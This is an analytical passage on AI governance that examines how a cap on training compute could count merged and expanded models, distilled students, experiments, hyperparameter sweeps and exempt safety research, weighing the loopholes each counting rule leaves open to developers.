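The European Commission had advice from the same pool of experts but didn't adopt this rule. Its guidelines include the compute behind all the combined weights, whether the developer averages them or uses them as a starting point. The Commission's rule is better for a cap because a developer can't shrink the count by changing how it combines models, though the count will overstate the capability of some models.

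Ensembles would still escape, because they produce no new weights. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final AI system, which can consist of several models and other software. This would include every member of an ensemble, but it could also make a product illegal for combining largely unrelated models that are each lawful, such as a chatbot and a speech recogniser.

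### Reusing part of a model

In model expansion, a developer copies a small trained model's weights into part of a larger model and then trains the larger model. It learns faster than it would if all its weights started as random numbers. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. In one comparison, the expanded models matched ordinary ones with about half as much compute, even though training the small model took only 1% of the total.

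The lineage total would barely reflect such a saving, because it rises only by the small model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest setting the threshold for expanded models at half the usual figure, or at a fifth to allow for the largest savings. Under a cap of 10^24, that would mean 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23.

The evidence for those numbers is thin, since much of it comes from small, older models, and the 76% is for an image model. The adjustment would also mix two kinds of count, because a lineage total records operations that took place, whereas the lower limit estimates how many the developer avoided. Many other techniques make training more efficient, and a cap doesn't correct for each of them. Adding the small model's full compute is cruder but easier to apply consistently.

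Copied layers are harder to deal with. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and a developer might take 10 of the 40 layers of a model that took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train and train new layers around them. Counting compute in proportion to the layers copied would add 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could have produced those ten layers in that form with so little, because they were trained as part of the whole network and ordinary training runs every example through all 40. Proportional counting would also let a developer take the most useful layers of several large models while counting only a fraction of those models' compute.

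The European Commission's wording includes the compute used to train the combined weights, which could mean the copied layers' share or the whole run. Counting the full 6 × 10^23 better reflects how the layers were produced, but it gives absurd results when the copied part is tiny. A company that reused one small component from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be at fifty times the cap before it had trained anything.

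Frozen components also complicate the count for the new training. Suppose a developer attaches an image-reading part to a language model and trains only the new part. The language model's weights stay fixed, but they still take part in the computation. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter, compared with six for a trainable one. The training signal still has to pass through the frozen weights, and the developer saves only the two operations that would work out how to adjust them. With 70 billion frozen parameters, 5 billion trainable ones and a trillion tokens, the new training takes

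(4 × 70 × 10^9 + 6 × 5 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

If the developer counted only the trainable parameters, it would report 3 × 10^22, about a tenth of the true figure. The compute from the language model's earlier training is added to the true figure, because the language model's weights are part of the finished model.

### Should an ancestor ever stop counting?

An expiry date would spare developers from tracing very old models. Algorithmic progress is another reason to have one. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer can match a two-year-old model that took 6 × 10^23 FLOP with a ninth as much compute, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator could count the old model at this smaller amount. But estimates of progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the reduction over two years could be anywhere from 9-fold to 3,600-fold.

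Dropping old ancestors from the count entirely would be worse. Weights don't degrade with age, so a developer that continues training an old model keeps the benefit of the earlier training. Developers would have a reason to train a large base model now and wait until it no longer counted before training it further.

A rule could instead stop counting an ancestor's compute after heavy retraining, on the theory that little of the original is left. Suppose the rule drops the ancestor's compute once the developer has trained the weights again with more compute than the old count. If the new training is ten times as large, this hardly helps the developer, because the ancestor makes up only 9% of the total. But if the new training is only slightly larger, the developer can chain runs again. For example, it could train the same weights in stages of 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with each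 stage erasing the previous count. The stages add up to 2.35 × 10^24 FLOP, but the count would never go above 9.7 × 10^23.

There is a better case for a minimum share. Pistillo and Villalobos propose one for fine-tuning, which would count only if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, whether at once or over several rounds. They get this from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. The errors in their data vary by about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%, which they can be confident is real. This requires multiplying compute by

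0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or adding 14.4%, which they round up.

The calculation treats fine-tuning as more pre-training. But Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note that some methods have greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. OpenAI's o1 also improved a great deal with probably less than 10%. A 15% minimum would let regulators ignore ordinary fine-tuning, but it would also leave out some of the most productive training.

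A lineage cap has less need for this kind of minimum, because a small stage adds little to the total. The total is distorted when a model inherits a small piece of a very large ancestor. It would make more sense to ignore ancestors that supplied only a small share of the final model's weights, perhaps up to 1% for all such ancestors combined. Without the combined limit, a developer could assemble a model from a hundred pieces, each small enough to ignore. A small set of weights might still matter more than its size suggests, so inspectors would need the power to count it anyway.

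### What happens when a model reaches the limit?

The main objection to a lineage cap is that a model's compute total can never fall. Once a developer has used the whole allowance, it can no longer train the model to refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request, correct a flaw or learn about recent events. The cap also applies to everyone who builds on the model, so a small firm could break the law with an afternoon of fine-tuning because another company had already used up the allowance.

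Much of this maintenance needs little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. For a base model pre-trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, an update of the same proportion would take 9 × 10^21, so an allowance of 10^23 would cover 11 such updates. The law could provide this allowance by setting two limits, such as 9 × 10^23 for pre-training and 10^24 for the lineage. The allowance would eventually run out, and it would be too small for reasoning training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, but a cap is supposed to stop large additions to a model's abilities.

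Casper and colleagues propose another approach, which is to exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the work doesn't also make the model more capable. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from capability training and can itself improve a model's capabilities. This problem matters more under a cap, where calling a run "safety work" could make illegal training legal. A fixed reserve is safer because the developer doesn't have to prove what the training was for and gains nothing by mislabelling it.

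California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, suggests a third approach. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. If someone fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model. Below those thresholds, it counted only as a derivative. A cap could use this structure and give each derivative a fresh allowance, so that no model would ever be barred from further updates. But a developer could then chain runs again by making a derivative of a derivative.

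Without any special rule, a developer at the limit can also put filters around the model, leaving the weights unchanged, or go back to an earlier version with a lower total and train that differently. The second option works because the abandoned version is not an ancestor of the new one. In the example, a developer unhappy with the merged model could return to the base and again have 4 × 10^23 FLOP to use.

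Finally, the developer can start a new family from random weights. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years it could match a model at the 10^24 FLOP limit with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, leaving almost nine tenths of the allowance for improvements. Lock-out is therefore temporary if research on algorithms continues. Under a treaty that also restricts this research, as MIRI's would, starting again would help much less, and the reserve for maintenance would have to be larger.

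## Does training on another model's outputs make it an ancestor?

A developer that starts a new family from random weights can still take a lot from its old model by training the new one on the old model's answers to millions of questions. The new model inherits no weights, so a lineage total that follows only weights restarts from zero.

Training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model is called distillation. In one form, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, as it would on any other text. Training data generated by an AI model is called synthetic data. In the other form, the student trains on soft labels, the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Soft labels carry more information than finished text, but the developer needs closer access to the teacher to get them.

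### The three costs

Erben and colleagues separate three uses of compute in training on synthetic data: training the teacher, running it to produce the data, and training the student. Training on text written by people involves only the third.

Take a teacher with 10^11 parameters that its developer trained on 10^13 tokens. The teacher writes 10^11 tokens, which make up a tenth of the training data for a student with 10^10 parameters. At two operations per parameter per token to run a model and six to train one, the costs are:

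| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 10^11 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Training the student | 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^22 |

The student's total is 6 × 10^22 FLOP if only its own training counts, 8 × 10^22 if generating the teacher's outputs counts too, and about 6.1 × 10^24 if the teacher's training also counts. The first two totals are far below a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the third is about six times the cap.

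### Who counts what

Aguirre includes the training compute of the larger model that supplied the data in a distilled model's total, which gives 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues reach the same total if the developer trained the teacher itself, because they regard that training as integral to developing the student. If the developer pays to query another company's closed model, it must count the queries, using an estimate if necessary. They don't say whether any of that model's own training counts. If it doesn't, the student's total falls to 8 × 10^22, so the same student could have two very different counts depending on who owned the teacher.

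Erben and colleagues never count the compute used to train a frozen teacher. They count the compute used to run it only when its outputs are specific to the student, the same test they apply to other inputs. They exclude the compute used to generate text that could train any number of models, because they see this as a form of dataset creation. The student in the example therefore counts as 6 × 10^22.

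They do count soft labels. If the teacher in the example scored all 10^12 tokens of the student's training text, running it would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times as much as training the student. Counting soft labels but not written answers is odd when the text is fixed in advance, because the developer can store either one and reuse it for another student. The distinction makes more sense when the teacher scores answers that the student has just produced, since those depend on the student's current state.

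The European Commission takes a middle position in its July 2025 guidelines. Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including any data they discard. They don't have to count the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". The student therefore counts as 8 × 10^22 towards the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the teacher generated ten tokens for every one the developer kept, the count would be 2.6 × 10^23.

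If the synthetic data is public, the compute used to generate it doesn't count either, because the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) didn't include this exemption. That draft would have counted the compute even when the data came from someone else's model, with reasonable estimates where the developer lacked exact figures. The final wording doesn't say who must have published the data or when, so a developer could generate a data set, put it online and then argue that the compute behind it no longer counts.

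The guidelines are less clear when a company distils its own model. In another passage, the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A student might therefore legally be the same model as its teacher. But the annex excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission doesn't explain how to reconcile the two passages.

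New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, originally covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed them from the law's scope and adopted California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Because the amendments aligned the two states' definitions, they provide little evidence about whether the original rule would have worked.

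### How much does a student gain?

Regulators could ignore the teacher if distillation saved hardly any compute, but studies from before 2025 suggested large savings. Pistillo and Villalobos collected results in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, or were about ten times smaller than their teachers. They put the saving at up to about tenfold.

More recently, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at whether companies with little compute can use distillation to catch up with those that have ten times more. Its best-documented case is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

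| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude on the mathematics test but only several-fold on the science test, where the smallest student scored less than half as much as its teacher. A regulator who looked only at the mathematics results would greatly overestimate what the students had gained.

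Evidence across many tasks is more limited. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but doubts that the reduction is tenfold.

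None of the three counts for the student in the example reflects this. With a fivefold saving, the student would perform like an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Leaving out the teacher gives a fifth of that figure, while including the teacher's training gives 20 times as much.

The transfer itself can take very little compute. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Generating them takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8 × 10^20. Together that is less than a thousandth of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that went into R1. Counting the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it, as the Commission does, therefore makes almost no difference in a case like this.

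### The gap if the teacher is left out

DeepSeek reported that directly developing DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the training of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek had distilled to improve V3. They conclude that the real cost was much greater, and that a law allowing such omissions would encourage developers to move compute into exempt activities.

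The incentive is real, but the omitted compute may be modest. DeepSeek built the published version of R1 on V3's base model. If V3's teacher was a similar version, V3's count already included most of the teacher's compute and left out only its post-training. Post-training was about 20% of R1's total, so adding that post-training would raise V3's count from a little over 3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^24.

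The gap would be larger if the teacher came from a separate family. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a model above a regulatory threshold, never releases it, and sells only a distilled student that falls below the threshold. A cap would make this harder, because training the hidden teacher would itself be illegal. The obvious teachers would be models that predate the cap or come from countries outside it. Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many models had already passed 10^24 FLOP suggests there would be plenty of these.

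A developer could also train a series of models, each under the cap and each learning from the one before. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it could train one model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, use its outputs to help train a second from random weights with another 9 × 10^24, and then use the second's outputs to help train a third in the same way. If the teachers' training doesn't count, each model is legal, although 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP contributed to the last one. It's unclear how much each round would add. Epoch AI thinks learning from a rival's model mainly helps a company catch up with it, which suggests the gains from repeated distillation might soon run out. But a student with as much compute as its teacher and better algorithms could well surpass it.

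### The trouble with counting the teacher

The full count fails most obviously with web text, much of which now comes from AI models. Aguirre's exception for text that a person has significantly changed helps little, because web pages rarely record such changes. If a new model's training text included output from 50 of the models above 10^24 FLOP, their training could add 5 × 10^25 FLOP or more to its count. That is at least fifty times a cap of 10^24 FLOP, before the new model's own training is counted.

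Even a carefully documented data set can leave outsiders guessing how much compute went into the models behind it. UltraFeedback is a collection of rated answers that developers use to train models to give answers people prefer. Its makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. If each of the 17 had taken as much compute as the teacher in the example, the data set would add 10^26 FLOP to the total for any model trained on it.

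That would be far out of proportion to the training involved. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar method in one stage of training its Tülu 405B model. Erben and colleagues estimate that the part of this stage they would count took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A count of 10^26 FLOP would be 200,000 times larger.

Small students would also get counts that are far too high. By the usual formula, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the size of R1's smallest student, on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba used about that many tokens for Qwen2.5. With R1 as an ancestor, the student's total would be about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than R1's own. And a company whose main model was just under the cap couldn't legally distil it into a cheaper, weaker version.

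### A rule for deliberate distillation

One way to avoid these results is to count a teacher only if it supplied more than a minimum share of the student's training data, such as 5%. This would exclude most of the individual models whose text a developer collected from the web. But it would also exclude R1, because R1's 4 billion tokens are only about 0.02% of the student's 18 trillion. Measuring the share within each stage of training would include R1, whose answers made up most of the final stage. But a developer could get around that rule by mixing the teacher's answers into pre-training, where they would again be a tiny share.

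It makes more sense to ask how the developer got the data. A rule could cover data that the developer generated with a model, paid someone else to generate, or chose because a particular model had produced it. Text from a general collection of web pages would be exempt. Publishing the data wouldn't remove it from the count, which would close the loophole in the Commission's wording.

Deliberate distillation usually leaves evidence, such as bills for queries and the code that collected the answers, and the teacher's owner may notice it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, as many as in the example. A developer's reason for choosing a public data set would still be hard to prove. Erben and colleagues also warn that auditors may not be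 able to tell whether data is synthetic or which model produced it.

The regulator must then decide how deliberate distillation affects the student's compute count. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two solutions for thresholds. The first covers a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold. Under a cap, this rule would ban every student of an over-limit teacher, including R1's smallest student if the limit were 10^24. It also wouldn't stop a developer from using lawful teachers in sequence.

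Their second solution is to lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, which would work better for a cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a distilled model could use up to 10^23, so the student in the example would be legal at 8 × 10^22. A developer using teachers in sequence would have only a tenth of the normal allowance for each new student. Companies could still make small versions of their main models. The biggest advantage is that inspectors wouldn't need to know how much compute went into the teachers, whether there was one or 17.

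Like the lower limit for expanded models, this combines the compute a developer used with an estimate of the compute it saved. The estimate is better supported here, because tenfold is slightly more than Epoch AI thinks distillation saves across many tasks. Adding the teacher's full compute is also a much worse alternative than adding the compute of a small model that is later expanded.

The lower limit should not apply when a model learns from its own outputs or from an earlier version of itself, because the lineage total already includes that teacher's training. The limit would also have to apply only above a minimum amount of data. Otherwise a developer near the cap would lose nine tenths of its allowance by using a few thousand AI-written examples. Since 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, the minimum would have to be well below that, perhaps 100 million tokens from all outside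 teachers combined.

Even then, a tenfold reduction would be too small for narrow skills. The compute savings in mathematics were far larger, and a student model might acquire a dangerous skill with equally little compute. Regulators would have to test distilled models directly for such skills, however little compute their developers had used.

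## Do experiments, failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps count?

A teacher model leaves a trace in its student's training data. But much of a developer's research compute adds neither weights nor data to a finished model, and gives the developer only knowledge of what works.

### What happens before a final run

Before a developer commits months of chip time to a large model, it trains small ones to test ideas, such as a new design or different training data. It repeats the promising tests at several model sizes, because some improvements disappear as models grow.

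A developer also has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust. A common method is a sweep, which means training many small models that differ only in these settings. Ten learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), five batch sizes (how much text each step uses) and four mixes of data give 200 combinations. If each trial takes 10^22 FLOP, the sweep takes 2 × 10^24, which would occupy 1,000 H100-equivalents for about 23 days at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

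Final runs also waste compute. When a chip fails, the developer reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Suppose a 26-day run saves a checkpoint every hour and crashes 100 times. It loses half an hour per crash on average, which adds up to about 8% of the total time. The hardware formula for training compute includes this lost work, but the formula based on parameters and tokens leaves it out because it counts each token once. Developers also discard work on purpose, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint when a model's errors suddenly jump.

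Finally, some models never reach the public. A developer may abandon one that disappoints, or finish one and keep it for internal use.

### How much compute goes into all this?

The best evidence comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu's (2026) analysis for Epoch AI. It compares what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

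| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures are an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They didn't disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu worked it out from each model's estimated FLOP:

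cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed NVIDIA H800 chips costing $1.50 to $3.00 each per hour, and 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training, with lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. At 25% utilisation and $2.00 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million. Across those ranges, the cost of the same run varies almost fivefold. To allow for the delay between research and release, they compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting and ending one quarter later.

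MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's research figure covers only what it paid outside computing providers. If it also did research on its own chips, its true share is lower than 12.3%.

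These are also shares of spending, whereas a cap would limit operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because researchers stop to fix bugs or wait between jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently as final runs, final runs would still make up less than half of each developer's FLOP, at about 18% for OpenAI, 22% for Z.ai and 37% for MiniMax.

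Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. The OpenAI estimate is also getting old, and the split may have changed as the company grew. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives more recent totals. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. These totals don't show how much of the research money went into final runs.

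### Should discarded work count?

*Measuring Training Compute*, a set of recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, doesn't count the compute used on discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues don't count it either. They see experiments as advancing the field in general, like the years of earlier research that benefit a new model but that nobody adds to its compute.

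Casper and colleagues would count experiments, failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps. Developers often train a model, test it, and retrain it until it does what they want. Sometimes they train several versions and keep the best. The rejected versions contribute no weights to the final model, but the developer needed them to arrive at it. Casper and colleagues fear that developers would move compute into this work too if it were exempt, and they criticise the Forum's guidelines for inviting that. They concede that it's unclear what to do about basic research that a developer later uses in a model.

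The comparison with earlier research fits some experiments much better than others. If a developer discovers a better training method, all its later models benefit, and so do its competitors once they hear of it. But a sweep that finds the right learning rate for one particular model mostly helps that model.

Denain and Wu looked for signs that knowledge spreads between companies. If it does, companies behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

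Adding up the compute of all the trials greatly exaggerates how much selection improves the final model, though Casper and colleagues are right that selection helps to shape it. Suppose all 200 trials used the same settings and differed only by chance. In the data behind Pistillo and Villalobos's scaling law, errors vary by about 1%. If that is the standard deviation and the variation is roughly normal, the best of 200 trials would have an error just under 3% below the average. By the same scaling law, a single run with 200 times the compute would reduce the error by 55%. A sweep over different settings can help more than repeated trials of the same ones, because a bad learning rate can ruin a run, but it gains little once the settings are close to the best ones.

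The danger of relabelling depends on what else the cap counts. Under a lineage cap, a developer can't hide half of a final run by calling it an experiment, because the cap counts the compute used to train any weights the finished model inherits. The developer could train a large "experimental" model and distil it into the official one, but a rule on deliberate distillation would cover that. The developer uses the remaining compute only to learn something, and this compute adds the least to any one model.

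Unreleased models are a more serious gap. Erben and colleagues define cumulative compute as the computation that contributes to the "final deployed model". That makes sense for the EU's law, which regulates models that companies put on the market. If a cap used the same definition, a developer could train a model far above the limit, call it a discarded branch, and use it internally for years. So a cap has to apply to every model a developer trains, released or not. Discarded branches need their own compute counts too, because a developer can keep the weights and return to them later.

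### Is a sweep one run or many?

Unusually, the MIRI draft covers sweeps explicitly. Scher and colleagues list "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" among the processes that count as training runs. They don't define "large-scale", which could refer to the number of trials or to their total compute.

Read literally, the clause treats the whole search as one training run. The 200 trials would total 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's limit, so the search would be illegal even though the developer never trained a model with more than 10^22 FLOP. But the draft also defines a training run as a process that optimises "an AI's parameters", and the sweep produces 200 separate AIs. On that reading there are 200 runs, each at 1% of the limit.

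Under the second reading, the developer might not even need permission for the whole sweep, because it could keep every run below the draft's reporting line by making each trial 1% smaller.

It's reasonable to treat some searches as a single run. In population-based methods, the developer trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. Weights pass from trial to trial, so the surviving model descends from several of them. In an ordinary sweep, each trial starts from random weights, and nothing passes between trials except what the researchers learn.

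The single-run reading would also bring back the problem of splitting. If a developer ran 20 trials, studied the results, and chose the next 20 a week later, it would be hard to say whether that was one search or two. Researchers usually plan experiments in light of earlier ones, so a company's entire research programme could look like one long search.

It would be better to count compute differently for the ban and for the duty to report and get approval. The ban would apply to each trial separately unless trials shared weights, because its purpose is to prevent any single model from becoming too capable. The duty to report and get approval would apply to the sweep's total. Inspectors would learn of a sweep of 2 × 10^24 FLOP before it began and could check that it consisted of independent small models, but the treaty would not treat it as one very large model.

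### Which model should the experiments count towards?

Under a lineage cap, experiments can count only if a rule assigns them to particular models. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the developer uses the results of its 2 × 10^24 FLOP sweep to train four models, each from random weights. A language model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a coding model takes 3 × 10^23, and two small models take 5 × 10^22 each. All four are legal if the sweep doesn't count. If it does, there are several ways to assign its compute to the models.

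| Rule for the sweep | Language model | Coding model | Each small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Equal shares | 1.1 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| In proportion to the final runs | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| By project, with the sweep recorded under the language model | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
| By date, with the language model starting first after the sweep | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
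| By date, with the small models starting during the sweep | 8 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^23 |

Equal shares are simple, but a developer can shrink them by training more models. The language model is 10^23 FLOP over the cap, and training a fifth model, even a tiny one, would bring it down to exactly 10^24. Proportional shares are much harder to manipulate. Under that rule the language model counts as 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would have to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on final training of other models to bring it down to 10^24.

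Both rules are hard to apply in time, though, because the regulator has to decide whether the language model is legal before its final run begins, when the other three models may exist only as plans. If planned models count, the developer can announce several and never train them. If they don't, the entire sweep counts toward the language model's total, as it would if the developer had no other use for the results.

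Assigning compute by project avoids this, since the developer names a project when it starts the experiment. But the count then depends on the developer's own labels. The developer could record the sweep under a project that it later abandons, and the compute would never count towards a finished model. Auditors could object if the language model's code used settings from that sweep, but many results are harder to trace. For example, when researchers learn that a method fails, they leave it out, so the code doesn't show that they relied on the experiment.

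A date rule needs the least judgement. Each experiment counts towards the next model whose final run begins, so inspectors only have to check start times. In the last row of the table, however, the developer makes all four models legal by starting the final run of one small model after 90 trials and that of the other after 180. Each small model's total then includes 9 × 10^23 FLOP of trials, and only the last 20 trials count towards the language model. The developer has still done the same research and trained the same models, using the same total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

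If a lineage cap had to include experiments, proportional shares would be the best of these rules, perhaps with a correction once the developer's other models existed. But the correction might come after the developer had finished an illegal model. A per-run or lineage cap would work better if it excluded independent experiments. Under a cap on the developer's or the state's total, the same sweep adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to that total, regardless of which models benefit.

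### How much compute do discoveries need?

A cap that excluded experiments would mainly let existing research continue, though it would also free some chips for more. If a cap had forced OpenAI to cut its final runs by 90% in 2024, it would have freed about $450 million of compute. Moving all of that to the rest of OpenAI's research would have increased that research by only about 10%, because experiments and other work already used most of the budget.

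Counting experiments toward the cap might not slow this research much either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single trial in the sweep above uses 250 times as much. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading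 a model's training across many chips, needed the capacity of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half with only eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

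This may understate the compute involved. Papers usually leave out failed experiments. The catalogue also omits anything that companies developed in secret and later tests at larger scale, which can take far more compute than the original discovery. On the other hand, the researchers had no cap, and with less compute they could have used smaller models and stopped unpromising experiments sooner.

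The compute used to make discoveries has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A limit on a developer's total experiments could then have more effect than Barnett's historical comparison suggests. A per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP would still have little effect, since each innovation's total is usually spread over many smaller runs.

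The catalogue covers only pre-training, so it offers little evidence about reasoning training, the source of much recent progress. Still, Barnett's results make it hard to defend a per-run cap as a way to stop algorithmic progress, and they cast doubt on all but the strictest limits on experiments. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, thinks caps would need other measures to support them, such as legal restrictions. The treaty includes one, restricting research on AI algorithms directly.

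### Should safety research be exempt?

If experiments don't count toward the cap, most safety research needs no exemption. But if the cap covers all of a developer's research compute, safety experiments would compete for it with work on new capabilities, and a company short of compute might cut the safety work first.

Casper and colleagues' exemption for work that only reduces risks to society would help here. It covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also mention filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data and testing models for national security risks. The MIRI treaty's technical body could authorise safety evaluations as case-by-case exceptions, including ones that involve training above the usual limit, but the United States or China could veto this.

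Tests and filters are fairly easy to identify. Safety research is harder to identify because it often improves capabilities too, which is the reason Erben and colleagues gave against exempting safety training. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities, and they count any work that improves capabilities at all toward that limit, even if it also improves safety. They admit there are many borderline cases and that companies could misclassify work without deliberately lying.

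An exemption for safety research might cover little compute if companies claimed it honestly. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is one week at one company, and Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down. An exemption would give companies a reason to do more safety research, but also a reason to label other research as safety research.

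To catch false claims, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects they classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the exempt compute were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it from the description. With stronger auditing, Larsen and Dean think the error could be limited to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of that size is small enough for a rough picture of how a company uses its chips, but it is at least as large as Anthropic's entire share for safety.

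A ceiling on the exemption would limit the damage from mislabelling. If a developer could exempt safety research up to a tenth of its total research compute, Anthropic's work in that week in July would have been well within the limit. A company that filled the whole exemption with mislabelled capabilities research would exceed its cap by about 11%, much less than it could gain from a few months of better algorithms.

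## What would a cap on a developer's total compute cover?

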